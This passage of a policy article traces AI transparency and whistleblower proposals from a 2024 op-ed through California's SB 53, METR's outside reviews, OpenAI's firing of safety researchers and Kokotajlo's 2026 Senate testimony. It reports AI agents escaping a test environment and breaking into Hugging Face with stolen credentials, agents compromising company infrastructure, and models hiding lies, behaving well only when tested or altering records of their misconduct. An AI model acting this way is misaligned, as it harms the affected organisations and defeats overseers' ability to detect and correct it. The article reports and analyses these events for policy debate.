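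This was narrower than what the letter's signatories had asked for, although the National Law Review said the clause took "notable steps" towards meeting their concerns. Kokotajlo accepted the limit. In their August letter, he and Saunders praised the bill for protecting only disclosures to government officials, and on the podcast he agreed with Ball that the law should not protect people who publish a company's intellectual property. This largely answered Achiam's fear that safety staff would reveal dangerous secrets whenever they saw fit.

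The bill would have prohibited retaliation against whistleblowers, which was more than Kokotajlo asked for. On the podcast, Ball described the protection they wanted as a shield against lawsuits, and Kokotajlo said that the company could still fire a whistleblower. He cared most that speaking up should be legal. When he left OpenAI, some people had advised him to sign the exit agreement and criticise the company anyway, saying it would never dare to sue. He had not wanted to break a contract, and he thought many others would report concerns to the government only if the law allowed it. He is probably right that legality matters to conscientious people, but keeping their jobs matters to them too.

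Using the clause without the rest of SB 1047 would also have created a problem that Kokotajlo and Ball did not discuss. The rest of the bill, which Newsom had vetoed, contained the safety requirements that employees could report a company for breaking. If a company ignored a safety plan it had published voluntarily, an employee could rely on the clause only when the danger amounted to critical harm, unless the company had broken some other law that protected whistleblowers. For Ball's system of enforcement to work, lawmakers would have to make at least some of the disclosures compulsory or write a broader clause.

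Kokotajlo particularly liked the idea of an anonymous hotline to the government. He imagined a company that discovers its model is being dishonest and penalises it for every lie staff catch until they find no more. This may have made the model honest or taught it to hide its lies better. If the company already uses the model for most of its research, stopping to find out would put it behind its rivals. Kokotajlo did not trust a few people with such a conflict of interest to decide. He wanted a worried employee to be able to ask technical experts at a body such as the AI Safety Institute, who might find nothing wrong or might tell the government that the risk was unacceptable. The SB 1047 clause would have sent the report to the attorney general, who is less obviously qualified to judge a training method.

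### Self-governance and trust in OpenAI

The two men supported the same measures for different reasons. Ball thought companies should largely govern themselves for the next few years, and that public information would give them better incentives. Kokotajlo wanted binding regulation that would take some decisions about frontier AI away from companies. He considered transparency the most important thing to require by law, and thought it would also prepare for stronger rules because lawmakers would know more when they wrote them.

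They also disagreed about OpenAI. Kokotajlo repeated his charge that competition led OpenAI's staff to rationalise risks, and he expected staff at other AI companies to do the same. He called it a "crazy open secret" that nobody had a plan for making AGI safe. The closest thing to a plan he knew of at OpenAI was a short appendix to a paper by its superalignment team, and most people he had asked expected the idea in it to fail.

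Ball considered the leading companies "pretty responsible actors". He saw OpenAI as a young company coping with extraordinary growth. He compared predictions of a safety disaster there with the predictions of Apple's collapse he had heard throughout his childhood. But he did not think his hunch about OpenAI's culture should decide policy.

This disagreement was partly about whether developers could make AI safe by trial and error. Ball leaned towards thinking they could. Kokotajlo agreed for existing models, which he compared to the uncrewed test rockets that SpaceX can blow up and learn from. He thought developers approaching AGI would need the caution of a crewed launch, because they might not get a second try if a system was running their research and deceiving them. Ball conceded that he did not know who was right, and that companies had an incentive to assume trial and error would be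 enough. The companies were also the only ones able to investigate the question properly, so even someone who trusts OpenAI has a reason to want its safety cases published.

### Could companies get round the measures?

Labenz supported the proposals but doubted that companies would follow them in good faith. A company that disliked publishing a model spec, for instance, might stop writing one, train its model to maximise users' ratings instead, and claim that this was more democratic. Ball admitted that any rule might worsen the problem it was meant to fix, but he did not expect companies to distort their research much to avoid disclosure. He argued that companies need models that follow instructions, so work on alignment, which means making a model pursue its developers' intended goals, also improves their products.

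Kokotajlo mostly agreed for the time being but expected safety and profit to conflict near AGI. In his example, researchers find a way to read a model's reasoning reliably, but using it triples the computing power needed for the same performance. A company would then have a strong reason to choose the cheaper model and play down the safety it had given up. If he is right, Ball's reassurance will no longer hold near AGI, when honest disclosure matters most.

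A company could also push out likely whistleblowers, and Labenz thought something like this might already have happened, with some people leaving by choice. Ball replied that perhaps 250 people really matter at these companies. He said he was betting that many of them had integrity and that some of those would be too valuable to lose. Kokotajlo agreed that companies might exclude every potential whistleblower from important decisions, and called the protections worthwhile but "definitely not a total solution".

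Labenz added that companies were telling fewer of their own staff about new research. Ball expected this to continue as they tightened security, and hoped that published documents would at least bring in ideas from outside. Outside ideas might improve a company's research, but they would not replace employees who knew about its tests and could notice and report false statements about them.

Labenz therefore wanted outsiders to inspect models during training. Kokotajlo was completely in favour, though he supported government involvement only for lack of a better option. Ball was open to outside checks but thought government would do them badly, by policing what models say and missing more serious dangers. He preferred private evaluators such as METR, and pointed out that merchants had developed insurance over centuries to deal with the risk of losing ships. Insurers have a financial reason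 to judge risks accurately, but learning how took them far longer than Kokotajlo expected AGI to take. The lack of outside testing is the most serious objection, because whistleblowers can expose only what somebody inside has noticed.

Critics had also accused Kokotajlo of "safety-washing", or making weak precautions look rigorous, by using the term "safety case" so loosely. He understood that in some other industries a safety case must meet strict standards and may have to include a numerical estimate of the risk. He replied that the documents could start short and improve under public pressure. He expected people to ask harder questions as models became more powerful, which would force a company's press office to get answers from its researchers. Even a poor safety case would give critics something specific to challenge. But the proposal would not stop a company from using the model if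 the company refused to improve its safety case.

### Reception

Few people published detailed responses to the op-ed. Labenz, despite his objections, called the recommendations "very compelling". *We need to know what's happening with AI*, a later article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, quoted Ball and Kokotajlo in support of greater transparency. It also quoted Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who said that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". One reader replied that calls for transparency had become "something of a mantra" and asked for practical ways to share test results without leaking sensitive information to competitors or hostile states. Ball and Kokotajlo had suggested redactions and anonymous announcements, but had not worked out who would decide what a company could withhold.

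The collaboration affected how Ball saw Kokotajlo's warnings. He said on the podcast that Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast had described what following AI in 2024 was like so accurately that he could not "easily discount" Kokotajlo's warnings of catastrophe. The forecast is better evidence of Kokotajlo's judgement about the pace of AI than of his view of the danger, because predicting the rise of chatbots is different from predicting that AGI will escape human control. Ball had also become more confident since August that very capable AI would arrive soon, after seeing OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons before it answers, and an Anthropic model that could operate a computer. He now thought policymakers should plan for it, although he still expected businesses and governments to take longer to adopt AI than most forecasters assumed.

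## What became of the proposals, and what he has asked for since

California has since enacted some of the op-ed's proposals, but Congress has enacted none. Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. According to AIWI, the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreement influenced the new law. AIWI's claim concerns the whole dispute, in which Kokotajlo was one of several participants, and is not evidence that the op-ed had any effect.

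### What California's law covers

According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that takes more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train or modify. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and any role outside evaluators played.

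*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the arrangement as a bargain in which companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

| Measure in the op-ed | Law in December 2026 | Company practice |
|---|---|---|
| Announce major new capabilities when observed | SB 53 requires a public report only at release; the state gets summaries of risks from internal use | Some companies have let outsiders test unreleased models |
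| Publish the model spec | SB 53 has no such requirement | OpenAI and Anthropic publish theirs by choice |
| Publish safety cases | SB 53 requires a framework and risk summaries, but no full argument that a model is safe | Companies publish risk reports of varying detail |
| Protect whistleblowers | SB 53 protects some safety staff; federal bills are pending | Companies have hotlines and policies against retaliation |

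The law's first serious test came in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information for a task. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that none of this triggered the law. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, reported that OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach.

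OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as a model behaving in a way that could get past another organisation's security and compromise that organisation's confidential information. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, which revived parts of SB 1047, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

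The op-ed might not have caught the Hugging Face attack either, since Kokotajlo and Ball had asked companies to announce new capabilities, not accidents.

An earlier dispute shows what a safety case could have added. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's published framework seemed to require. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models able to work autonomously over long periods, and that this one could not. It also said it had no definitive way to measure that ability, so it relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement. The framework allowed outsiders to make the accusation, but they could not settle it without knowing why those experts trusted the proxy tests, which a good safety case would have had to explain.

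The law has changed least on model specs, since companies that publish them still do so voluntarily. The think tank IFP has called on Congress to legislate for transparency about them, along with incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

Ball became a senior policy adviser at the White House and, according to his *Biography*, the primary staff drafter of its AI Action Plan. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), he and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating large AI companies instead of individual models, because computing thresholds go out of date and some dangers come from how a company conducts its research. He joined OpenAI in July 2026 to lead a team working on policy and the company's internal governance, Axios reported in *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026).

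### Outside review

In 2024, Labenz's main objection to the op-ed was that nobody outside the companies would test their models. That has partly changed. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and examine non-public evidence about the risk of agents causing harm inside the companies. The companies could decide which non-public evidence went into the public report but, according to METR (2026), had no editorial control.

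METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) reports that where progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. Publishing results from internal models comes close to the op-ed's first measure, except that the companies took part voluntarily and could withhold evidence.

In September 2026, Newsom also signed two California laws that set criteria for independent AI verification organisations and create a register of AI auditors by 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The laws may make audits more trustworthy, but registering auditors does not make frontier companies hire them, which SB 1047 would have required.

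### Who can safely raise the alarm

SB 53 solved a problem the op-ed had left open by giving employees safety rules they could report a company for breaking. Large developers must follow their published frameworks, and the law protects covered employees who report a breach. If Ana, the invented tester, worked for a company whose framework required four weeks of testing, she could tell the attorney general that her managers had allowed only one.

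If the framework set no minimum, she would need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a catastrophic danger. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the threshold at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The law also protects fewer people than SB 1047 would have. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility, and the final text covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor or an engineer on another team who found the same evidence would have to rely on more general laws.

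The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with bipartisan support, would set a lower threshold for protection. It would protect employees who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or public health or safety, even if nobody had broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues noted that federal employees have worked under this standard for decades, and that courts have not required an imminent catastrophe.

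The bill would also stop companies from using contracts to force retaliation disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered a nearly identical text, also covering contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. LawAI, a legal research group, wrote that the controversy over OpenAI's exit papers had helped convince lawmakers and others that new legislation was needed.

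Other bills would regulate the companies more broadly. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, proposed audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reported that a revised version set no binding federal safety standards. The rival MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three had become law by 4 December. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

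### The October 2026 dismissals

On 29 September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump, who called it "morally binding". One of its four commitments was to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Two days later, according to Koch, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave few details, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). Bloomberg had reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan,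 2026).

The researchers denied going beyond their jobs. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job, and gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning readable. He said he had removed sensitive details from the material he shared, and that OpenAI told him it had lost trust in him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang said an IT error had given her access to an executive's email, and that she had opened it by accident and reported it within minutes.

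These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator could still share something the company had not cleared. But OpenAI has not said publicly what Korbak told METR that he should have withheld, so outsiders cannot judge whether he broke a reasonable rule or annoyed his employer by being too helpful.

Congressman Greg Casar said OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers". Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, withheld judgement on the firings but doubted that the law would help the researchers. California protects whistleblowers from dismissal when they report to the government, law enforcement or people within their company, and SB 53 follows the same pattern. Bullock knew of no law that protected disclosures to private safety organisations, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. The federal whistleblower bill would not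 obviously have helped either, since it is designed for warnings to the authorities or within the company, and METR is a private nonprofit.

The Right to Warn letter asked for more. It called for staff to be free to take concerns to a suitable independent organisation, a description that fits METR, as long as they protected trade secrets. But by late 2024 Kokotajlo had accepted a law that covered only disclosures to government, and had said that a company could still fire anyone who made them. Even if Congress had enacted exactly what he and Ball discussed on the podcast, OpenAI could have fired all three.

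Whistleblower law also may not suit this case, because the researchers say their work was authorised. They needed a clear rule about what staff may tell an evaluator, and someone other than OpenAI to settle disputes about it. Without these, a company can keep a promise to admit evaluators and still make its employees afraid to talk to them.

### What Kokotajlo told the Senate

Kokotajlo had testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, the day before the dismissals. He now led the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, and *AI 2027* had brought him a much wider audience. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) said that several swarms of AI agents had gone rogue and that at least one had seriously compromised OpenAI's infrastructure. One of his main complaints was that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of these incidents and had allowed it six days on the premises.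 He compared this to inviting someone to Jurassic Park to investigate a worker's death and forbidding questions about the other dinosaur escapes.

Nolan also reported the six-day limit and wrote that critics had faulted OpenAI for giving METR too little time and access. In a 2026 letter, Senator Richard Blumenthal had already asked OpenAI whether it had restricted what METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, could see.

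Kokotajlo considered this access urgent because he expected outsiders to learn less and less by studying the models. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test may soon reveal almost nothing about what they will do in a new situation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had apparently scored reasonably well on alignment tests beforehand. For several years researchers have also been able to follow much of a model's thinking by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but he thought that period was ending. And as models become better hackers than people, a misaligned one might alter the records of its misconduct.

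If he is right, a company could in good faith publish excellent test results for a dangerous model. Reports written only at release would then be a poor safeguard, and investigators would need to see how the company trained the model and what the model did in everyday internal use.

He also asked for a deliberate slowdown, which the op-ed had not proposed. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting this to, for example, 10 per cent. The rest could go to safety research and to serving customers, which would lower prices. AI company leaders had already agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", but Kokotajlo told the senators that the leaders had not yet meaningfully done so and that the government should intervene.

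A cap like this would be difficult to enforce. A model uses the same chips in much the same way whether it is writing code for a customer or for its own successor, and companies would have an incentive to classify research as something else. Kokotajlo proposed judging the policy by whether progress towards automated AI research at the two companies visibly slowed. But much of the evidence about that progress is inside the companies, so detecting a slowdown would depend on the transparency he was asking for.

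### Publishing evidence or opening the laboratory

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, made a related case five days before his testimony, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argued that it was too early to talk about auditing companies' safety claims, because most of those claims were too vague to confirm or refute. She thought companies and outside investigators should first produce far more evidence about the risk of losing control of AI, and publish as much of it as possible.

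Publication would let companies copy one another's safety methods, which they find hard to share privately for legal and social reasons. It would also bring in scientists who do not profit from faster AI development, and let readers judge whether an evaluator did competent work. Cotra accepted that companies would need to redact some intellectual property. METR itself had published its methods for the Hugging Face report but not its prompts or code.

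Cotra's argument raises a problem for the op-ed's request for safety cases, because a company can write a polished argument that its model is safe before anyone knows how to test the premises. But Kokotajlo's worry also applies to her remedy. If a model behaves well only when watched, evidence from it could mislead every scientist who reads it.

The AI Futures Project has proposed going much further in a supplement to *AI 2040*, its plan for a slower and safer transition to advanced AI. The plan assumes that the United States and China agree to limit AI development and can verify each other's compliance. Under its preferred arrangement, "total research transparency", companies would do their AI research in data centres that log everything.

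Nobody could directly read the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or certain other sensitive data. Researchers at the data centre could read everything else, including code, prompts and the models' reasoning. Anyone elsewhere could request the same information, and anything sent out would also go into a public database. Members of the public could also buy computing time at the data centre and run experiments on partly trained models.

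To stop anyone from smuggling out the weights, the data centre would send out only about a megabyte per second. At that rate a ten-terabyte model would take nearly four months to leave, but a description of a new training method could get out almost immediately. The plan allows this intentionally because it would make most methods public, whereas in 2024 Kokotajlo and Ball had been willing to let companies keep their methods secret.

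The project argues that publishing the methods would weaken the incentive to race. A company might now develop a model whose reasoning people cannot read because it fears a rival will do so first. If everyone could copy the technique at once, the company would give up a safety advantage and gain little in return. Public training records would also help expose a company that published one model spec and secretly trained its model to follow another.

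The obvious drawback is that secret projects could copy the methods too. The project very roughly estimates that 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, 47 per cent if US and Chinese auditors work on site and release redacted reports, and 14 per cent if researchers cannot leave or communicate with the outside. It still prefers openness because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than secret projects. It also concedes that companies that could not hide their results might avoid safety research that could embarrass them.

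That judgement is harder to defend without the treaty. Unless countries also limit how companies and governments use computing power, publishing every advance could help the most reckless developers catch up. Kokotajlo's requests to the Senate were more modest and did not depend on China's agreement.

### How soon he expects it to matter

Kokotajlo told the senators there was about a 50 per cent chance that companies would automate AI research and development by the end of 2028. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast published on 27 November, he said full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027. That brings his even-odds date forward by about a year.

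His opponent was Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, who gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance of a "software-only singularity" within three years. In this scenario, AI systems keep finding better ways to use a roughly fixed supply of chips and data, and each improvement speeds up the next, until perhaps ten years of progress take six months. Kokotajlo's 50 per cent and Erdil's 10 to 20 per cent refer to different events. Companies could automate AI research and progress could still speed up only modestly, for instance because testing new ideas takes more chips. Kokotajlo put the chance of the rapid takeoff itself above 50 per cent.

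The two also disagreed about how reassuring it was that current AI systems mostly behave well. Erdil thought it was too early to pause, while Kokotajlo said people would probably lose control of AI within a couple of years unless the companies slowed down substantially. But both thought the world needed a plan even if Erdil's odds were right, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it might need a global treaty on superintelligence.
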